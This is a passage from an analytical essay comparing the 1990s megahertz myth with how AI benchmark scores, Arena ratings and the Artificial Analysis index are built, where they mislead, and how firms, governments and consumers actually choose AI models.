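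If the new machine performs 50 percent better, the result is 600,000 ÷ (400,000 × 1.35) = 1.11, a price rise of 11 percent. If it performs 80 percent better, the result is 600,000 ÷ (400,000 × 1.56) = 0.96, a fall of 4 percent. An error in measuring performance can make a fall in prices look like a rise, and it carries over into official figures for investment and productivity.

The early studies covered mainframes, the large computers that organizations used before PCs. Many economists measured a machine's speed by the time it took to add or multiply, although additions made up only 13 to 25 percent of the instructions that computers ran. By the late 1980s they had moved to measures based on a mix of instructions, such as MIPS. When they turned to PCs in the 1990s, nearly all used megahertz, which Triplett called "a step backward".

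He acknowledged that some economists who used clock rate may not have understood its faults. Others understood them but used clock rate because it was available for many models, while benchmark results were harder to get and not always comparable from one year to the next. These economists were in much the same position as a shopper comparing a dozen computers who knows that clock rate is a poor measure but finds no other figure printed on all the boxes.

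Using megahertz instead of benchmarks may have made little difference to price indexes. Triplett cites a 2003 study by Chwelos that calculated PC prices both ways. Prices fell by 39.6 percent a year when performance was measured by benchmarks, and by 39.3 percent when it was measured by technical specifications, including megahertz. Over ten years, an index that started at 100 would fall to 0.65 by the first method and 0.68 by the second. Chwelos also found that a megahertz was worth more on each new generation of Intel chips. But he accounted for cache size and chip generation separately, so clock rate mostly had to account for differences within a generation, which it does well. Triplett warned that the two methods might not have agreed so closely in simpler studies, but he still concluded that crude measures of speed might be less inadequate in practice than they seemed in theory.

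### Experiments on stated AI accuracy

A claim that an AI system is right 89 percent of the time is also hard for most users to check. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach published an early study of how people respond to such figures. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies in which people relied more on an AI when either its stated accuracy or the accuracy they observed was higher. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin also found that both kinds of accuracy affected trust, while the confidence the system reported for each answer had little effect.

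*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that when an AI's stated accuracy differs from the accuracy people observe, the observed accuracy often matters more. The paper's own experiment supports this. The researchers showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Each participant received one of five introductions to the system and saw one of five sets of cases, which contained different numbers of errors. The researchers measured how closely people's trust matched the AI's real performance, and the set of cases explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. The only introduction with a reliable effect warned that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could change the result a great deal, and it affected only people's ratings of individual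 predictions.

But the participants never learned which predictions were right. They had to form an impression from a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They therefore adjusted their trust in response to more output from the same system, without testing it. The lack of feedback may also be why their judgments did not improve over the 15 cases.

Nizri and colleagues did show people the outcomes. They divided 150 online workers into five groups, and each worker saw 20 forecasts of the chance of rain, said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. The groups saw different versions of the forecasts. One version corrected for a known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. The researchers used a standard formula for this, in which *p* is the stated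 probability:

perceived probability = p^0.71 ÷ (p^0.71 + (1 − p)^0.71)^(1 ÷ 0.71)

According to this formula, people treat a stated 90 percent as about 79 percent, so the corrected version displayed high chances as even higher. Workers who saw it followed the forecasts more closely than any other group, and a similar experiment on loan approvals had the same result. But the groups reported about the same trust in the system, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect of changing the number.

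Loconte and colleagues asked 373 people to read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, and to judge whether each was true. Each account came with the verdict of a fictitious lie-detection program, which some participants were told was 54 percent accurate and others 89 percent. People are usually no better than chance at spotting lies, so the participants could hardly check the program themselves.

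The program's accuracy had only a small effect on how far participants departed from its verdicts. They adjusted each verdict on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the program judged an account to be a lie, they moved the verdict toward "true" by an average of 21.8 points if the program was 54 percent accurate and 17.0 points if it was 89 percent accurate. When it judged an account to be true, they moved the verdict toward "lie" by 7.8 and 2.7 points, respectively. The difference between the programs was about 5 points in both cases. It can't be attributed entirely to the stated accuracy, because the verdicts shown really were right about 54 or 89 percent of the time.

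Participants would have been more accurate if they had trusted the higher number. The better program scored 0.90 alone at telling truth from lies, and people using it scored 0.76, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They resisted its verdicts of lying most when its confidence was highest. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to call someone a liar, although part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a verdict at the end of it can be adjusted in only one direction. Participants were paid £1.80 for about 20 minutes, and nothing happened to anyone who was wrongly accused. The researchers excluded 52 people who could not pick out the program's stated accuracy from six options afterward.

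This is the opposite of the megahertz myth, in which buyers gave a number too much weight. One possible reason is that each participant saw only one program. Someone who reads "54 percent" with no other score for comparison may not realize how poor that is for a question with two answers, just as Hsee's students could not tell whether 20,000 entries was a lot. People who choose an AI model from a published ranking see many scores side by side, and in Hsee's experiments the figure that was harder to judge gained weight when people could compare options this way.

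## What AI headline scores measure and where they mislead, 2023 to 2026

Announcements of new AI models usually highlight a percentage on one benchmark, a rating calculated from people's votes, or a composite index. A one-point lead means something different in each case.

A percentage is the simplest of these. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding-agent company Cognition launched in October 2026, has 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model passes a task if its change is good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46 percent and three other models had 42, a difference of about five tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of such work, the standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

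√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 132) ≈ 0.043

where *p* is the share passed and *n* the number of tasks. With another 132 tasks of the same kind, the leader's score could easily have been 4 points higher or lower. The comparison is somewhat firmer than that because all four models did the same tasks, but a 4-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better at programming in general.

### Ratings from human votes

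On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also rates players in sports and online games. On the usual scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 17 points wins about 52 percent. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply train a model to memorize the answers. But the votes measure which answers people prefer, and those match the correct answers only when voters can tell which answer is correct.

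*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only their preferred version's rating. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

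To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one small model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If that margin is a 95 percent interval, the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 21 points above its true rating. Luck alone could therefore lift a model several places, even though voters would prefer a model with a true 21-point lead only 53 percent of the time.

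Developers gain more when the versions really differ. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Users may benefit from some of that gain if the developer releases the version that people voted for, but Singh and colleagues noted that Arena did not guarantee this. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top, but Meta released a different version to the public.

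The paper's simulations are less convincing than its experiment. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants should raise the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to voters less often than proprietary ones.

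Arena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit more models for testing and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. That is a reasonable answer on access, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem, because the highest of several noisy ratings is likely to be too high no matter which developer picks it.

A developer can also report results selectively without any private testing. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it said the model surpassed older OpenAI and Anthropic models in some areas but, according to Fortune (2026), did not say how the model compared with their latest ones.

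### Inside a composite index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these leading scores when it launched version 5 on October 27.

| Test | What the model does | Number of tasks | Weight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with many source files | 91 | 15% | rating of 1812 |
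| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 132 | 15% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks by typed command | 66 | 10% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research by typed command | 70 | 15% | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | 72% |
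| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 3,000 | 15% | 48 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, but it led only three of the nine tests. Five other models shared the remaining six.

AA-Briefcase produces a rating, which Artificial Analysis has to convert to a scale from 0 to 100 before averaging. It subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so the top rating of 1812 becomes 65.6 and contributes 9.8 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, a gap between two models' ratings would count for twice as much, even though the published weight would still be 15 percent. Similarly, an estimate inside one component of Intel's iCOMP moved the ratings more than its small weight suggested.

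Some tests with few questions also count heavily toward the index. One physics problem in CritPt is worth a quarter of a point, about 75 times as much as one factual answer in AA-Omniscience. Coding and science together make up half the index but have only 308 tasks. By the formula used for FrontierCode, chance in the selection of those tasks gives Claude Opus 5.5's index score a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-6 Astra was one point behind, at 57, but Artificial Analysis announced version 5 without margins of error. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes a lower and an upper bound with each score on its own composite index.

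Some scores don't come from a full set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Muse Spark a score of 31, with an asterisk marking it as an estimate.

Artificial Analysis is independent of the developers it ranks in that it sells no models, but it has commercial ties to the industry. In 2025 it offered AI labs and other businesses subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It wrote two of the tests itself, which together carry 30 percent of the weight. Cognition, which wrote FrontierCode, sells a coding agent. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the quality of the work in AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses all three to reduce any bias toward a judge's own model family, but other developers have no model on the panel. None of this shows that the scores are biased, but a buyer can't tell from the total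 score whether they are.

### The same model at 62 and at 37

The index also changes often. In January 2026, version 4 replaced several tests that had become too easy, and VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 on the old scale to 50 or below on the new one. By early September the top score had risen to 66. Artificial Analysis released versions 4.2 and 4.3 that month and version 5 in October.

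Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest setting, for example, scored 62 on September 2, behind only models from Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). It scores 37 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a later page that uses version 5.0.2. Meta's newer Muse Wonder scores 44 on that version. A buyer who remembered the 62 would think Meta's models had become much worse, even though the newer one scores 7 points higher on the same tests.

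Small revisions affect scores and rankings less. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade answers and updated one test, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

Changing the tests can also change the apparent gap between groups of models. Developers of open-weights models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3. In version 5 the best was 12 points behind, but its developer had not yet released the weights, and the best models with weights already available were 26 points behind. Someone deciding whether an open model was good enough would have found the case much weaker in October than in September.

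The older tests may have been too easy, or too similar to what every developer had trained for, to separate the best models. The move toward private tests, whose unpublished questions models can't have trained on, is a less likely explanation because the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private.

### Weights that suit someone else

An index can also rank models wrongly for a particular buyer when every score in it is accurate. Take two invented models with these scores:

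| | Coding | Mathematics | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 75 |

With equal weights, A averages 73.3 and B averages 71.7. A company that mainly wants to answer customers might instead give support a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each:

A: 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 64

B: 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.6 × 75 = 73

If coding and mathematics have equal weights, B ranks ahead once support gets more than 37.5 percent of the weight. The company therefore only needs to estimate whether support makes up more than about two fifths of its work.

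Real scores can produce the same reversal. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61 on CritPt, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63 and 72. A physics laboratory that counted only these two tests, in the index's own proportions, would give Opus about 60 and Astra about 67, reversing their overall order. A weaker model's category scores can differ even more. Machine-learning writer Raschka's breakdown of the index's data shows that Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 is an average of four category scores, including 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

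Artificial Analysis now publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. AA-Briefcase has 30 percent of the weight in the finance index, twice its share of the general one.

### Contamination and training for the test

Reweighting doesn't help if a component score is inflated. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard for outsiders to detect because most developers don't publish that data. To estimate its effect indirectly, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one estimate of quality for each model, then repeated the calculation without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998.

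Leaving out the flagged benchmarks did change the estimated distances between models. Zhu used the quality estimates to calculate how fast AI prices were falling for a given level of quality, and without those benchmarks the result changed by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6. For a buyer, contamination may therefore matter little to which model is better but a good deal to how much better it is, and so to how much more it is worth. The order of the top models could still change, because a correlation across models of very different quality can stay close to 1 even when neighbors at the top change places.

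A developer can also raise a score without using leaked questions, by training on similar ones. Singh and colleagues tested this by training versions of a model on data containing different shares of conversations from Arena, then testing each on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the benefit on other tasks was limited, so most users would get little from the higher score. Developers also had unequal access to Arena data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent.

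Artificial Analysis has responded by relying more on tests whose questions or answers it keeps private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled these tests' share of its index to 40 percent to make the index harder for labs to game, and version 5 raised the share to 60 percent. The protection is incomplete because the questions must be sent to the developer's computers when a model runs there. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors or for relevance to their own work. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats hidden tests and public voting sites as two forms of private evaluation, since both conceal part of the process, and warns that models can overfit to the subjects and formats popular on Arena.

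### Settings, software and cost

Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before answering. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, the best model of October 2026, scores 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36 at its maximum, slightly higher than Opus at its lowest. A headline score applies only to the setting used in the test, so a buyer who uses a lower one will not get the advertised performance.

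The highest setting may not be on sale. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 that scored 62 in September was available only to some of Meta's partners. The version other customers could use scored 61, so the difference was small in this case.

Scores also depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools, returns the results and controls when it stops. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by testing all models under the same conditions, but those conditions still affect which models pass. In one coding test, its grading software stopped programs after 60 seconds and so failed some that were correct but slow. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in September 2026 and regraded the models. A company that connects a model to its own software also changes the conditions.

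None of these scores includes cost, although Artificial Analysis publishes it separately. At their highest settings, Meta's Muse Wonder scores 44 and costs $6.95 per index task, while its Muse Ember scores 36 and costs $0.14, about a fiftieth as much. The most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.2 (max), also has the highest score, 65. It costs $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes on average, against a median of 13 minutes for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

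Whether 8 more points are worth fifty times the price depends on the job. Suppose, for illustration, that Muse Wonder's score of 44 and Muse Ember's score of 36 were the percentages of a buyer's tasks they completed. Wonder would complete 8 more tasks in every hundred and cost $681 more, or about $85 for each extra success. That might be a low price for checking contracts, but it would be far too high for sorting email.

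The price per token, which developers advertise, is a poor guide to the cost per task. Muse Spark 1.3 costs about 11 times as much per token as Muse Ember but 17 times as much per task. Across the market, Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price of a token was falling by about half each year, but the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. Cost matters more as the leading models become more alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top models had narrowed during 2025, and that competition was shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness in real work.

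### Tests that stop separating models

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models now score too high to tell them apart. A buyer can conclude that the leading models are very good at problems of this kind, but not which is best.

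Test makers can postpone saturation by removing easy questions, but this also changes the gaps between models' scores. For its index, Artificial Analysis left out 30 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2 because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 72 to 61. If both models would have solved all 30 omitted problems, their scores on the full set would be 84 and 78, reducing the lead from 11 points to 6 with no change in what either model can do.

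### The case for one number

Saturation is partly a problem of scale, and a composite index can correct for it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks in a way that allows for their difficulty. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then choose the values that best fit the known scores:

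expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73 percent, but for a model already 4 units above the difficulty, another unit raises it only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. On this scale, a small gain near the top of an easy test can represent as much progress as a large gain in the middle of a hard one. The method can also compare models that were never run on the same tests. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

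Benchmark results are strongly correlated across models, so one value per model can summarize them fairly well. Zhu's rankings hardly moved when he removed part of the evidence, as one would expect if most tests partly measure the same general ability. This correlation is the best argument for a single number, and because of it, a buyer with no time for anything else does much better to follow a good index than to choose at random.

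The version 5 scores suggest how far that advice applies. GPT-6 Astra's CritPt score comes from its high setting, and the other Astra and Opus scores come from each model's maximum setting.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 58 | 57 | 46 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 72% | 45% |

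The gap of 11 or 12 points on the index correctly predicts that Kimi K3.1 Pro will trail on all three of these tests. The one-point gap between the other two models predicts almost nothing. The larger gap also fails to predict the result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi has the highest score of any model. Correlations across all models are high partly because the comparison includes old and small models that are worse at nearly everything. A buyer choosing among the current leaders has already excluded those models, and the remaining differences depend more on the task.

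A very large difference in clock rate also usually identified the faster chip. But clock rate was already exact, so measuring it more precisely would not have helped anyone choose between a Pentium 4 and an Athlon. An AI score is a sample of performance itself, on a limited set of tasks and under particular conditions, so using more tasks and choosing them better makes it a better guide. These improvements help a buyer only to the extent that some of the tasks resemble the buyer's own.

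## How firms, governments and consumers choose AI models, 2024 to 2026

Records of which AI models firms used in 2025 don't fit a pattern of choosing purely by headline score, which would have sent nearly all use to the highest-scoring models. They also don't fit a pattern of choosing the lowest price at a given score, which would have sent most use to open-weights models (open models, for short).

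Most of these records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies and pay by the token. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter's public figures with business customers' usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They matched each model to its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

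### Scores, prices and use

Open models cost far less than closed ones with the same score. Demirer and colleagues estimated the gap with a regression on the logarithm of price, in which an open model's log price was about 2.0 lower than that of a closed model with the same index score. As a proportion, the discount is

1 − e^(−2.0) ≈ 0.86

or 86 percent. Their estimates ranged from 85 to 91 percent, depending on what else they took into account. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, puts the discount at about 90 percent.

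A model's score was a poor guide to its price. Among 152 models, the index alone explained only 10 percent of the variation in log prices, and prices at almost any score could differ by a factor of 100.

Closed models nevertheless handled most of the tokens. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open models' share stayed below 30 percent, but in their more detailed account it rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) put it at about a third in late 2025. They worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, and used OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens.

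Some of the decline in the autumn may have come from developers who left cheap open models for a free closed one, and so were not paying extra for a brand. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, and Aubakirova and colleagues note that xAI gave its model away for a time.

The cheaper models have since gained share. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported in July that US companies had sent more than 30 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week since February 8, with a peak of 46 percent. The Chinese share had been 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst said open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the top American ones. The price gap may have taken time to affect which models companies chose, although the Chinese models were also improving.

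Most use also went to models well below the top of the index. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 70, but about nine tenths of tokens went to models scoring 60 or less, and the median token went to one scoring 44, up from 30 in January. These scores come from an older version of the index and are not comparable with version 5. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by the blogger asator, reproduces passages from the journal version in which the researchers conclude that firms used falling prices to move to more capable models, so the average price they paid per token stayed fairly stable.

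People used higher-scoring models for some kinds of work than for others. In the month to early December 2025, the average score of the models used was 51 for programming and 47 for science, but 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. A firm translating product descriptions has little reason to pay for a model that can solve research problems. No model led in every kind of work, and models with similar scores were often the favorites for different jobs.

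These choices could all be sensible. The hardest to defend appear in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which also uses OpenRouter data. Nagle and Yue found that many users kept choosing a closed model when an open one both scored higher and cost less. Moving those users to the better-scoring open models would have cut the average price by more than 70 percent. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. That total is very uncertain, because OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market and their other methods gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

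A buyer who followed a current index would have chosen differently, so these choices are evidence against the idea that firms simply follow the headline score. The choices may still have been sound, because Nagle and Yue compared models only on benchmark scores and price per token, not on cost per task, and firms may also value reliability, privacy or support. Nagle told MIT Sloan that companies have some valid reasons for not switching, such as the cost of changing models, which the savings estimate leaves out. He thought other reasons were misconceptions.

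Price seemed to have little effect on developers' choice of model. Across the models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but developers used it about one and a half times as much.

But better models tend to cost more, which hides the effect of price in a comparison like this. Demirer and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing what different companies charged to run the same open model. There, a 10 percent lower price was associated with about 12 percent more use. Some of the increase may have come from OpenRouter's software, which can pick a cheaper host automatically. Even so, the contrast suggests that developers respond to price when they know two products are the same, and that they don't see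 two models with equal scores as the same product.

### What usage records leave out

The records count tokens rather than buyers. If one company runs a coding agent that uses a billion tokens a month and 99 small firms use a million each, the company accounts for 91 percent of the tokens (1,000 ÷ 1,099). Its choice of model would look like the market's choice even if every other firm chose a different one. Programming made up nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter, so heavy users like this probably have a large effect on the totals.

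OpenRouter's customers are also mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups. They can test a model on their own work, which makes many of them expert buyers. The Azure data cover more established companies, but nearly all the widely used models on Azure during the period studied came from OpenAI.

Most importantly, usage records do not show why people chose a model. A developer who picks a high-scoring model for programming may have read the index, tested several models or copied a competitor. One who stays with an old closed model may have compared it with newer ones or may not know they exist. Intel's poll of PC buyers in about 1992 had the opposite weakness, since it covered what they believed but did not report what they bought.

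Some reasons for these choices come from a16z's yearly survey of chief information officers at 100 large companies. a16z is not a neutral source, since it invests in OpenAI, as The Decoder notes. a16z (2025) reported that companies had become much better at combining several models to balance performance and cost. In the next survey, it found that many OpenAI customers still used older models because they "work well enough", and that switching costs were rising. According to TechRadar, the intended use mattered most in choosing a model.

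Azure's records cast some doubt on the claim about combining models. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent more than 90 percent of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mostly experimenting, not assigning each job to the model that did it best. Azure's customers are not the companies that a16z surveyed, so both findings could be right. Executives may also have described a policy that their firms had barely begun to follow.

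### How people choose models at work

Interviews can reveal more about the reasons for a choice, although they involve far fewer people. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but low scores influenced their decisions more than high ones. A sharp drop could prompt a team to look for a bug, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Even after a good score, people working on products and policy wanted further tests, often built around their own use, before they relied on a model. A software developer said they had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

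Researchers were more willing to accept a higher score as success. One AI team lead said that a paper would not get published if its method did not beat the benchmark. Researchers in that position compete partly on the benchmark itself, whereas a company has to use the model it chooses.

A senior engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Clock rate was similarly unreliable for comparing chips of different designs. Participants found benchmarks most useful when the test closely matched the work the model would do. For a developer of speech recognition, the share of words a model gets wrong is almost a direct measure of product quality. By contrast, a student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in a clinic.

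Buyers who use a benchmark score only to rule models out can still make the megahertz mistake. Public bodies that set a minimum clock rate could exclude a fast chip, and a minimum benchmark score can likewise exclude a model that would have done the buyer's job well. The practice is safe only when any model scoring below the minimum would also fail at the job.

Many of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed were building or improving models, not buying them. All the interviewees took part because they had experience with benchmarks, so they probably knew more about their faults than most people who choose a model.

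For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science about how they chose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by score. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90 percent of the choices. Another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab.

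Several researchers tried models on their own tasks, stopped when they found one that was good enough, and reused it in later projects. Three used leaderboards to narrow their choices. Only the three who studied language processing faced pressure to use a top-ranked model, because their reviewers expected comparisons with the best available systems.

One interview participant couldn't evaluate a benchmark score by itself, saying, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". All eight participants preferred rankings based on people's votes, partly because they found them easier to understand. Seven wanted leaderboards to include cost.

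The study's title refers to its finding that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that five of them barely knew of leaderboards. The researchers showed each participant examples during the interview, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression. The finding about recommendations is more convincing because it concerns what people had already done, but eight people, recruited through one university department and their acquaintances, can't show how common that behavior is.

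People who choose a model on a colleague's advice may still be relying on headline scores. If one person in a laboratory recommends the top model on a leaderboard and ten colleagues adopt it, all eleven have followed the ranking, but only one would mention it in an interview. PC buyers in the 1990s also asked knowledgeable friends, some of whom must have told them to look for more megahertz. Word of mouth helps only if the person giving the advice has tried the model on similar work.

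### Governments

Public agencies often buy finished AI products, such as a chatbot for residents or a tool that checks permit applications, and depend on the vendor to describe how well they work. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, created a form for vendors to fill in, the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions include how the vendor measures performance and what results the product currently achieves. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analyzed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

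On 21 of the 39 forms, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure. The other 18 forms gave results, but some of these vendors gave an overall score and described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Kuehnert and colleagues do not count how many did this. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset.

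A score on an unnamed test can mislead a buyer even if it is perfectly accurate. Take two invented chatbots that answer residents' questions:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on routine questions | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on difficult questions | 50% | 75% |
| Share of routine questions in the vendor's test | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy the vendor reports | 90.5% | 83.5% |

A city where 30 percent of questions are difficult would get these results:

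A: 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5 percent

B: 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 75 = 86.9 percent

The city would do better with B, but an official who saw only the two reported figures would choose A. A tender that asked for 2 GHz at least held every bidder to the same requirement, whereas here each vendor can choose the test as well as report the score.

Some vendors gave business results instead, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. This is closer to what many officials want to know. A city finance specialist told the researchers that the technical details did not matter, and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" But a time-saving figure has the same weakness as an accuracy figure unless the vendor explains which reports it tested and how long they used to take.

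The form's design gives vendors little reason to explain. The coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry, and vendors generally have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. Its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that the answers are accurate. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and many described their products in advertising language. Publicly disclosing a weakness could help a competitor or bring legal trouble.

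Some officials followed up on vague answers in the forms with further questions, and vendors may have disclosed more in private. Agencies also looked for certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO standards, which cover a company's security and general practices but not whether its chatbot gives correct answers. The study did not track which products the agencies bought, so it can't show that a reported accuracy figure won a contract. It found that many officials had no score to rely on, which is a different problem from relying too much on one.

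These vendors had volunteered for a coalition that promotes openness, so others may disclose even less. However, a government with more bargaining power than a small city could demand more disclosure.

### Consumers and cheap trials

Consumers are the closest counterpart to the PC buyers in Intel's poll, but the market records contain little information about them. Demirer and colleagues set out to study business use, not people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly. The OpenRouter totals include people who use apps built on its models, but the app's developer often chose the model for them.

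One episode suggests that price and convenience can matter more than scores. For most of 2025, developers used xAI's models on OpenRouter overwhelmingly for programming. In late November, the share of role-playing and other general uses rose sharply. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to xAI making its model free through some consumer apps, though they inferred the link from the timing and had no data on individual users. If they are right, many of the new users used the model because it was free and in an app they already had.

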